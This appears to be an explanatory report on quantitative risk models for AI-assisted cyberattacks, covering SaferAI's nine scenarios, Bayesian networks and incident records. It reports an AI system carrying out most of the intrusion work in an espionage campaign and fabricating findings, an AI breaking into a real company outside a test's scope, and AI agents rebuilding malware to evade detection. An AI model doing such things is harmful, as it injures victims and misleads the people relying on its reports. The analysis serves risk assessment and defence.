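The missing scores are a problem for anyone relying on EPSS. The low scores are weaker evidence against it, because some flaws with a low probability of exploitation will still be exploited. If 100,000 flaws each had a 1% chance of exploitation, a perfectly calibrated system would give them all a score of 0.01, and attackers would still exploit about 1,000 of them.

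### Estimating losses with FAIR

None of these systems estimates what an attack would cost a particular company. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is meant to do that. Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style calculation to cyber risk. Analysts estimate how often attackers will try, how likely they are to succeed, and how much the company would lose. Each estimate is a range of values with probabilities attached. A computer then draws from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

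Suppose, using single figures for simplicity, that attackers try four times a year, succeed one time in twenty, and cause $2 million in damage with each successful attack. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. A safeguard that halves their success rate saves $200,000 a year, so it is worth buying at $150,000 a year but not at $300,000. We can't determine this from a CVSS score or a red cell in a risk matrix.

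FAIR doesn't predict which flaws attackers will exploit, so it can't be tested against KEV as EPSS can. A proper test would compare its estimates with companies' actual losses, but a company may go many years without a serious attack. Dollar figures can also make guesses look like measurements. Jackson and colleagues add that some FAIR-style models treat their quantities as independent or nearly so, the same mistake that made it misleading to multiply the probabilities of the kill chain's stages.

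### When AI risk models agree on the order

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models of AI risk can help with decisions even when the size of the risk is uncertain. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but rank interventions in the same order. The workshop report describes this agreement as "a positive signal" that may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

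The value of the agreement depends on why the models agree. Suppose two teams model AI-assisted attacks on a company that already has one filter against them. One team expects 10 attacks a year and the other expects 1,000, so their damage estimates differ a hundredfold. Both assume that a second filter would stop half of the remaining attacks and that better backups would cut the damage by 30%. Both will rank the filter first, because multiplying every figure by 100 can't change the order. The company can therefore choose without settling how many attacks to expect, but the agreement gives it no extra evidence that the filter works.

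But if the two filters stop the same attackers, as defences at fully correlated stages of a kill chain do, the second filter adds no protection and the backups are the better purchase. Both teams would then have made the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

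Two teams' models can also omit the same threat. If neither team has thought of bribery, both will undervalue a defence against it. The teams may also rely on the same sources, such as experts or test results. Some researchers now ask language models to stand in for experts. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates are so similar to the ones being assessed. Two teams that consulted the same language model might agree simply because it gave both the same answer.

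Agreement between models justifies more confidence when they differ on something that could have changed the ranking. If one team assumes the stages are independent, another assumes they are closely linked, and backups come first in both models, the company can buy backups without knowing which team is right. It is better still if one model draws on incident records and the other on experiments, because an error in one source is less likely to appear in the other. Jackson and colleagues recommend using models with different assumptions, and they treat disagreement as useful for finding the assumptions that matter most. They also warn that a stable order of importance among a model's inputs shows only that the model is coherent, not that it is accurate.

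Comparing CVSS with EPSS provides a small real-world test of whether a second opinion helps, since CVSS is based on experts' views of severity and EPSS on evidence of attacks. Of the 268 flaws on both lists in 2025, two later joined KEV (0.7%), compared with 14 of the 1,651 on the EPSS list alone (0.8%), so agreement from CVSS added nothing. In early 2026 agreement seemed to help, with two of the 135 flaws on both lists joining KEV, compared with one of the 623 on the EPSS list alone. These numbers are too small to settle much, but they don't support assuming that a second opinion always helps.

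Even a well-founded ranking of risks can't establish that an AI system is safe enough to release. Two risk models that estimate the damage at $10 million and $10 billion a year may support the same safeguard, but a regulator still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues say that deciding this may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound above the regulator's limit would show that the risk is too high, but one below the limit wouldn't show that the risk is acceptable, because the omitted scenarios could push the total over it.

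## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Deciding whether a risk is tolerable requires an estimate of its size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first detailed attempts to estimate the size of risks from AI misuse. The team, led from SaferAI, built nine risk models, each covering one kind of cyberattack. Each model estimates the yearly loss in dollars with and without AI.

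The method has six steps. The researchers choose the scenarios, build a risk model of each, and fill it with figures that assume AI gives attackers no real help (the baseline). They then choose test scores to indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how much a system with a given score would change each figure (the uplift), and combine the answers in a computer simulation.

### Choosing the attacks

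Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector (the method of attack). For actors, Murray and colleagues used a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, running from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For vectors, they began with the seven attack types in Google DeepMind's basket. Some of those, such as phishing, are only one step in an attack, so the team worked out fuller descriptions with cybersecurity experts.

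| Actor | Vector | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur (OC1) | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small or medium-sized company |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Data theft and extortion | Small or medium-sized organisation with valuable data |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Phishing for access to sell to other criminals | Small or medium-sized company |
| Gang of about ten (OC3) | Denial of service | Bank, retailer or telecoms company |
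| Gang of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware | Small or medium-sized company |
| Gang of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware | Large company |
| Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
| Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Sabotage | Electricity company serving several states |
| Top unit of a leading state (OC5) | Espionage | Aerospace and weapons contractor |

The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, discarded unrealistic or near-identical combinations, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine would therefore be unsurprising, and it couldn't show how often AI helps in cyberattacks generally.

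### Tactics instead of trees

Murray and colleagues decided against using attack trees, an obvious way to model the steps of each attack. A tree describes the routes into one particular system, but they wanted a figure for thousands of different companies. Treating one network as typical would hide how AI's effects vary between networks, and there is little data at that level of detail. A full tree might also need more expert estimates than anyone could collect, especially if the experts had to judge how each step depended on the others.

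SaferAI used ATT&CK's tactics, of which there were then 14, rather than Lockheed Martin's seven stages because the larger set can describe both an amateur's short attack and a state's long one. For each scenario, SaferAI kept only the tactics at which a failure would end the attack. An expert gives one probability of success for each of these tactics, covering every time the attackers use it.

This saves a great deal of work, but a plain sequence of tactics loses the main strength of a tree, which is that it shows the attacker's alternative routes. Schneier's safe-breaker switches to the next cheapest route when a defence blocks the first. The researchers restore some of this by splitting certain tactics into techniques joined by AND, OR or CHOICE. CHOICE is for cases where the attackers can try only one technique per attack. If two independent techniques each have a 0.5 chance of working,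 the tactic's chance of success is 0.75 under OR and 0.5 under CHOICE.

SaferAI's models sometimes set the success probability of two early tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, at 100%, because an attack that fails there never begins. Any help that AI gives with these tactics then has to be counted elsewhere in the model, for instance as more attempts or a higher chance of success at a later step. This makes the models hard to compare with Google DeepMind's survey, in which preparation and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks.

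### Ten gangs and 2,000 attempts

Every model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. One model covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies, those with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are gangs with about ten members and $1 million in resources, who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal group. They steal a company's data as well as encrypting it.

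The researchers started with an estimate of 700 "affiliates", the criminals who rent ransomware, and assumed that about 200 of them were gangs of this type. They assumed that 40% of the 200 target companies of this size, which leaves 80, and that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, as in this scenario, so the final estimate is roughly ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40.

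SaferAI's researchers estimated the number of attempts a year in two ways. They first assumed that an attack takes about five person-days on average, since many fail quickly, so a gang of six could make six attacks a week. They thought this implausible for such a small group and halved it, which gives about 150 a year. Historical records gave an estimate of 350. The researchers settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

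Ten gangs making 200 attempts each is 2,000 attempts a year. The baseline chances of success at the main steps are:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% |
| Execution | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% |
| Lateral movement | 65% |
| Impact (here, encrypting the data) | 80% |
| Financial theft (the victim pays) | about 30% |

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives 10.9%, or about 220 companies a year with encrypted data, of which about 65 would pay. The researchers did not ask experts about AI's effect on steps with a baseline success rate of 85% or more, so the true product is lower if the attack also needs such steps. Damage consists of the ransom, which the gangs hope will average about $100,000, and the victim's recovery costs. At that average, 65 ransoms come to $6.5 million a year.

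That is a tiny part of cybercrime, which costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by one estimate that Murray and colleagues cite. They had to define each scenario narrowly to put numbers on it, so adding up all nine would not give the total risk from AI-assisted attacks.

The baseline is also very uncertain. One gang might make 75 attempts a year, or 40 gangs might make 500 each, for a total of 20,000. Proportional uplift is less sensitive to this uncertainty, because if AI doubles the success rate, losses double however many gangs there are.

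### From test scores to uplift

To link these figures to AI, the researchers looked at about two dozen benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. Each factor in a risk model depends on one of these two benchmarks.

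The researchers tell the experts that an AI system can solve a certain task and every easier one, then ask how well the attackers would do with that system's help. The experts base their answers on this description rather than on a percentage score.

Real AI systems don't solve every task up to some level of difficulty and fail every harder one. BountyBench doesn't rank its tasks by difficulty, so the researchers ranked them, mostly using language models, and checked part of the ranking against a human expert's. The best system for which they had results had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113 and the first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three ranked much harder. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the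 procedure is imperfect.

The researchers asked experts to estimate uplift only for the smaller-company ransomware model. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to produce 50 sets of figures, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's level of confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then compared their reasoning in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

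For the other eight scenarios, the researchers generated estimates by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and an AI security researcher. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to represent the best AI of the time, so the same model produced both a test result and most of the judgements about what that result meant.

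In the final step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Using one expert for each run avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's.

### What the simulations produced

With the AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Expected losses were higher still with an AI system able to solve every task on both benchmarks. The results showed no consistent sign that AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors was the main cause of uplift in every scenario, and the number of attempts was not the main cause in any.

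To compare contributions, they used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, losses would rise eightfold. By this method, the first change would account for a third of the increase and the second for two thirds.

By this measure, the three tactics with the most uplift were execution, impact and initial access. In the detailed results, lateral movement and privilege escalation are also in the leading group. The order varies a lot between scenarios, and initial access sometimes contributes negatively. The researchers did not estimate uplift for many of the tactics that already succeed almost every time, so such tactics had little chance of appearing on the list.

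Expected losses fell in two of the scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate the average by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess, and the highest value, then dividing the total by six. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and runs from 2 to 48. Its average is 15. If a simulated expert also guesses 10 but gives a range from 8 to 12, the average drops to 10, and the risk appears to fall by a third although the best guess has not changed.

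The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The same effect could have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

The smaller-company ransomware model is the only one for which the researchers could compare simulated experts with people. The two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by as much as 70%, for quantities such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage. These gaps compound when the simulation multiplies the factors, so the increase in total risk based on the people's estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

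The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because such a system could solve all the easier ones too. Two human experts gave odd estimates as well. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and the other gave the same answer for every task.

Nobody knows whether the people or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. Eight of the nine models rely on the simulated experts, so if the people were right, most of the published increases are too small.

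The workshop discussion may be more useful than the averages because it revealed a factual disagreement that could be investigated. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the main barrier to renting ransomware is getting accepted as an affiliate. LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to skip affiliation and reuse old ransomware that anyone can download.

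Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. That use is reasonable for the ransomware model, where people supplied the estimates. For the other eight models, the problem with the ranges can change whether a factor appears to rise or fall, so even the rankings should be used with caution.

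### Weak points and the researchers' replies

The models treat each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure. In a real attack, the intruders might get in but leave a trace that helps defenders catch them later, or copy only half the files. When attackers repeat a tactic, the expert also has to give a single number covering every occasion, even though moving between computers, for example, will probably be easier after the first time. The researchers accept these simplifications to keep the number of estimates manageable, and they suggest modelling partial success in future.

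Correlation between an AI system's abilities at different steps is a harder problem. Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps, but they account for some of this correlation. They ask for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, and every estimate assumes a particular benchmark score, which accounts for part of the link between steps. They also specify the type of attacker, so the estimates don't mix professionals with amateurs.

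Gangs within the same category differ, and some of the human experts thought AI would mainly help the weaker ones, which may carry out few of the attacks. After the simulation picks an expert and a benchmark score, it draws each factor separately. But an expert who underrates AI at one step has probably underrated it at the next, so the published ranges are likely too narrow. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report that estimating how every pair of factors is related would be laborious, because ten factors form 45 pairs.

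The models count harm only in dollars. The researchers chose one unit for simplicity and consistency, and they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, injury and death. Money is a fair measure of the harm from ransomware against a small manufacturer, but it works less well for a power cut that affects hospitals or the theft of missile designs. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and serious injuries separately from property damage, and a total in dollars can't be compared with a count of deaths and injuries.

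An average yearly loss also does not distinguish frequent small attacks from a rare disaster. Murray and colleagues say that modelling extreme losses separately would probably improve the estimates, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

Perhaps the most serious weakness is the use of two benchmarks for everything. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), yet the largest uplift was in phishing. That figure is based on what a language model inferred from hacking puzzles and software flaws. Several of the human experts similarly could not tell whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. The researchers say most other benchmarks were unsuitable, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model do the marking. They hope to fill the gap later.

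All nine models also assume that attackers can use an AI system without working safeguards and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading systems, and the second by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions raise the estimates, and either could become less accurate over time.

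### The indicators since 2025

The benchmark scores behind the "current AI" results are now far out of date, and they were already rising quickly when the researchers used them. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted in late 2025. For BountyBench, the researchers relied on a leaderboard that did not yet include the newest systems.

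The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) is a better guide to present abilities. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. The two OpenAI systems compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, although the institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No AI system had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026.

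The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had turned off the systems' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the systems extra access at the start. SaferAI's models also leave out safeguards and active defenders. Attacking a whole network is still much closer to a real attack than solving a set of puzzles, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had already welcomed the institute's ranges for this reason.

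The result suggests that SaferAI's other setting, in which AI solves every benchmark task, is now the more relevant one. But it is also the models' highest setting. If a much more capable system replaces one that already solves every task, the indicator and the estimated risk stay the same.

The $168 cost is also relevant to the number of attempts. The ransomware baseline assumes that an attack takes about five days of work. Human experts in the SaferAI study thought AI could drastically reduce the technical part of that work, while the simulated experts put more weight on other limits, such as the risk of attracting the police. Those limits still exist, but labour now looks much less likely to hold a gang back. Anyone updating the model should ask experts again how AI affects the number of attempts.

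### A network with defenders in it

SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks, though fairly sparse ones, in which a benchmark score feeds into each factor and each step depends on the one before. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks with more connections that instead estimate the probability that an AI system has crossed a threshold for intolerable risk.

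In the phishing example, some nodes in the network describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as the quality of email filters. The last node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A simplified example shows how such a network works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which phishing emails researched and written by an automated tool had a click rate of 54%, against 12% for conventional phishing. Suppose that AI produces one phishing email in ten and that these rates hold generally. People would then click on 16.2% of all phishing emails. The network can also use a click to estimate how likely it is that AI produced the email. Emails that are both produced by AI and clicked make up 5.4% of all phishing emails, so the chance is 5.4 divided by 16.2, or one in three. When new evidence changes an input, the network recalculates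 everything that depends on it.

Including the defence improves on SaferAI's models, because a company can see what better filters would achieve. But the network can require many probabilities. A node with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

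Jackson and colleagues published the phishing network as an illustration and did not calculate a risk with it. They concede that there is no standard way to turn an AI system's test results into probabilities. SaferAI surveys experts to try to do this, so the two proposals could be combined. Jackson and colleagues also say that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results when data is scarce, but a network will produce a result even if the probabilities entered into it are bad guesses.

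### Checking a model of events that have not happened

Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with flood records, but catastrophic AI risk has no such records. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, a risk model can't be shown to be valid unless someone compares it with outcomes, but its purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. The 22 experts did not resolve this problem, but they suggested ways to check parts of a model.

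In sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes an input and sees how much the result moves. This shows how much an error in that input would matter, but not whether the input is wrong. Murray and colleagues used this method and found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty about total losses. A better count of ransomware gangs would therefore help, but it wouldn't settle the size of the risk.

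The Bayesian-network paper lists further tests, some more conclusive than others. Asking specialists whether a model looks right is easy, but they may share the modeller's assumptions. A model whose structure is checked against established kill chains could inherit their faults. The strictest test is to give the model only the information available before an incident, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and see whether it would have predicted what happened. A model could clearly fail that test, but a few well-known incidents would be too few to check its probabilities.

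Past losses are also difficult to use. Workshop participants noted that sources disagree widely about the damage from attacks. Attacks carried out without AI, which serve as the baseline, are becoming harder to find as criminals build AI into their ordinary work.

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems. Researchers can give novice hackers the same challenge with and without an AI system and measure the difference. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with a risk model's estimates before adding them to the model. Data already used in a model can't serve as an independent test of it. If experts predicted that AI would barely improve the chance of initial access, but that chance doubled in a trial with similar attackers, that part of the model would be wrong.

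But a trial can test only the AI systems that exist at the time, and novices are a poor substitute for an experienced gang. Murray and colleagues add that nobody can run a realistic trial of a leading state's best hackers attacking an espionage target. The same is presumably true of an attack on a national power grid, so the scenarios with the worst potential consequences are among the hardest to check.

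## Records of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and how a report changes a model

Companies occasionally catch a state's best hackers attacking real espionage targets, which nobody could arrange as a trial. One example is the Claude Code espionage campaign that MITRE later added to ATT&CK. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing its full extent. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published its account in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

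### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic claims that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, or the choice of which data to take. In its web summary, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in through it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

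Anthropic published no logs. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. The operation peaked at thousands of requests, often several a second, too fast for someone typing instructions. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a reader. This is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't establish that Claude's share was 80–90% rather than 60%.

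The percentage is also ambiguous, because the full report describes it as a share of the tactical work and the web summary describes it as a share of the campaign. The attackers had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks, and counting that work would presumably lower Claude's share. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the web summary's mistaken reference to thousands of requests per second.

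The account is more believable because some of its details undercut its main claim. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outside experts disputed

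In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Lockheed Martin's team had relied on such traces to recognise its attackers in 2009. Security practitioners quoted by the news site The Stack made the same complaint. The site contrasted Anthropic with the security company Volexity, which had published indicators a month earlier for another group. Volexity believed that group was using language models.

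Without indicators of compromise, the report is much less useful to defenders. But these indicators wouldn't establish how much of the work Claude did, because they show that an attack took place, not who or what carried out each step. Checking the 80–90% figure would require access to Anthropic's own records.

Several academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* doubted the figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought it was still difficult to link the stages of a complex attack without people checking the results. She said existing tools and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the story was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and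 New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that AI had coordinated them.

Mitrokotsa's point about scripts matters most for a threat model, because if ordinary scripts would have worked as well, Claude gave the attackers little uplift even if it did 90% of the work.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Both companies had a commercial interest in that argument, since Meta had released open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

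### Assumptions that the campaign called into question

Earlier misuse models mostly estimate how much AI helps a person at each step of an attack. In this campaign, an AI agent also carried out the steps and linked them together. A model that covers only separate steps could miss the effect of this automation, unless the effect shows up as more attempts per attacker.

Google DeepMind found that weaponisation was the most common bottleneck in serious attacks. The espionage group avoided much of the expense of weaponisation by relying overwhelmingly on free, standard security-testing tools. Attackers without AI could use the same tools, so AI doesn't account for all of the saving.

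SaferAI's simulated experts had suggested that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Claude's invented results support the idea that it might mislead them. But a well-resourced group used Claude against 30 targets, which suggests that the group thought the benefits outweighed the problems.

An attacker's technical skill also appears to be a poorer guide to danger than is commonly assumed. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the other parts of their risk score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, reports that the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One set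 of criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes another case from the report, in which two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month.

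If amateurs can now run campaigns that used to need a gang, SaferAI's models need new estimates of the number of attackers of each type. But the September cases can't provide those estimates, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical misuse.

One of the September cases also challenges Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which works because attackers reuse tools that are hard to replace. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware whenever it was detected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders learn to detect them.

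These reports can refute a claim that AI only gives advice, but they don't provide the probabilities that a risk model needs. Even the success rate in the 2025 campaign is hard to use. Some attacks may have failed only because Anthropic was banning the group's accounts as it found them, and nobody has published how often the group succeeds without AI.

### A ledger of 289 reports

The largest collection of reports specifically about AI-assisted hacking is probably *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of attacks since 2023 in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it to find out how much attackers use AI, according to *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). The ledger had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

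| Year | Entries | Entries in which AI carried out attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Each entry has one of three grades:

- Confirmed (146 entries): the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence, such as the AI company's own records.
- Strong (110 entries): a credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that a language model seems to have written.
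- Suspected (33 entries): the use of AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or it comes from the attacker.

The grades cover whether the attackers used AI, not how much it helped them. For example, the entry for the North Korean group that asked a chatbot for the names of experts is graded confirmed, although the group could presumably have found many of them with a search engine. Of the 289 entries, 201 have only one independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

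"Cyberattack" has a broad meaning here. All five entries for 2023 involve faked faces or voices, including one in a fake kidnapping. The ledger also includes failed attempts, such as one that used a cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive. Five of the 27 entries for 2024, almost a fifth, come from a single announcement in February, in which Microsoft and OpenAI described five government-linked groups.

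Miessler acknowledges that the ledger has missed some attacks and got others wrong. According to the site, its figures are counts of published reports, "which is not the same as what happened".

### Broader records of AI harm

The AI Incident Database covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, even if there was no attacker. One entry concerns a July 2026 security test in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. Experts don't agree on what counts as AI, so the editors accept or reject reports using rules they add to as new cases come up.

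They record allegations without ruling on every claim, so their entry on the espionage campaign uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" when repeating Anthropic's account of what Claude did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automated monitor of news coverage, and its entry on the same case is less cautious. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) repeats the 80–90% figure as fact in one explanation for classifying the case as an incident. The same explanation refers to "confirmed breaches", though the confirmation came from Anthropic. Both records and the ATT&CK entry rely on Anthropic's account, so they should be counted as one source.

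The MIT AI Incident Tracker can't provide independent confirmation either. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, it takes its reports from the AI Incident Database. A language model classifies them, and the team has compared the model's classifications with human reviewers' in a pilot study of ten incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gives a very different impression from Miessler's ledger. Most of the tracker's recent incidents involving malicious people are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few are cyberattacks. This is probably partly because Miessler counts some voice-cloning frauds as cyberattacks. The two also draw on different sources. The AI Incident Database began with cases notable enough for the popular or research press, while many of Miessler's entries come from specialist reports by security and AI companies.

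Totals also depend on how the collectors work. When the database held 1,140 incidents, the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and readers submit only some of those to the database. Data from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* give Atherton's explanation some support, because incidents have received more coverage lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

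*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) suggests a more modest use for such a biased record. The paper acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, so it compares similar incidents to learn why some led to a response from those responsible and others did not. That can work even if we don't know how common the incidents are.

### Why a rising count isn't a rate

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of two years, and public reports cover 3% of them in the first year and 8% in the second. Recorded attacks would rise from 30 a year to 80, although only the reporting had changed. Nobody knows what fraction of real attacks become public, so an analyst can't work out the rate of attacks from the record.

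A count of AI-assisted attacks is even less informative about uplift. If 100 gangs that already send fraudulent emails start writing them with AI, the count could rise by 100 while the total number of attacks and the damage stay the same.

The proportion of entries in which AI carried out attack work is better evidence of change, because a proportional increase in reporting of every kind of attack wouldn't affect it. It rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. But journalists may prefer stories about autonomous AI, and AI companies have become better at looking for it, which could also raise the proportion. Guru and colleagues found a similar trend in Anthropic's own data, where the share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between two halves of a year. They say better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts for which they had enough detail, and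 those may not resemble the rest.

It is often hard to tell what AI contributed to an attack. Volexity was highly confident that the group it studied used language models, partly because the attackers made nonsensical decisions, but said that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Better AI will presumably leave fewer such clues. Jackson and colleagues say that the usual public trackers of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

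As attacks without AI become harder to find, analysts may also lack a baseline for comparison, even if they have a complete record of AI-assisted attacks. Jackson and colleagues think controlled trials may then be the only way to measure uplift.

### Registers and triggers

Incident reports are more useful for checking a model's individual assumptions. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a system that tracks the assumption behind each number in a risk model, the evidence for that assumption, and the modellers' confidence in it. With such a system, the people maintaining the model could see which assumptions new information might have overturned.

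Anthropic's example of a break-in that needed only minutes of human attention would be another reason to revisit SaferAI's estimate of five person-days for a ransomware attack. It wouldn't justify replacing five days with ten minutes, because the espionage group had different targets and had already built its software.

The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that important new evidence, not only a fixed schedule, should prompt an update. Jackson and colleagues give four plausible triggers: the release of a much more capable AI model, a report of a new kind of attack campaign, the results of a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption. They argue that a fixed schedule alone leads to too few updates when things change quickly and wasted work when they don't.

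Triggers have their own weakness, because somebody must decide what counts as "new" or "much more capable". Miessler's ledger gained an entry about every two days in 2026, so without clear definitions a team could end up constantly revising its model or explaining away one report after another. ATT&CK avoids that decision by updating on a fixed schedule, and the EU's code of practice sensibly combines regular reports with triggers.

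### Confidential channels and legal duties

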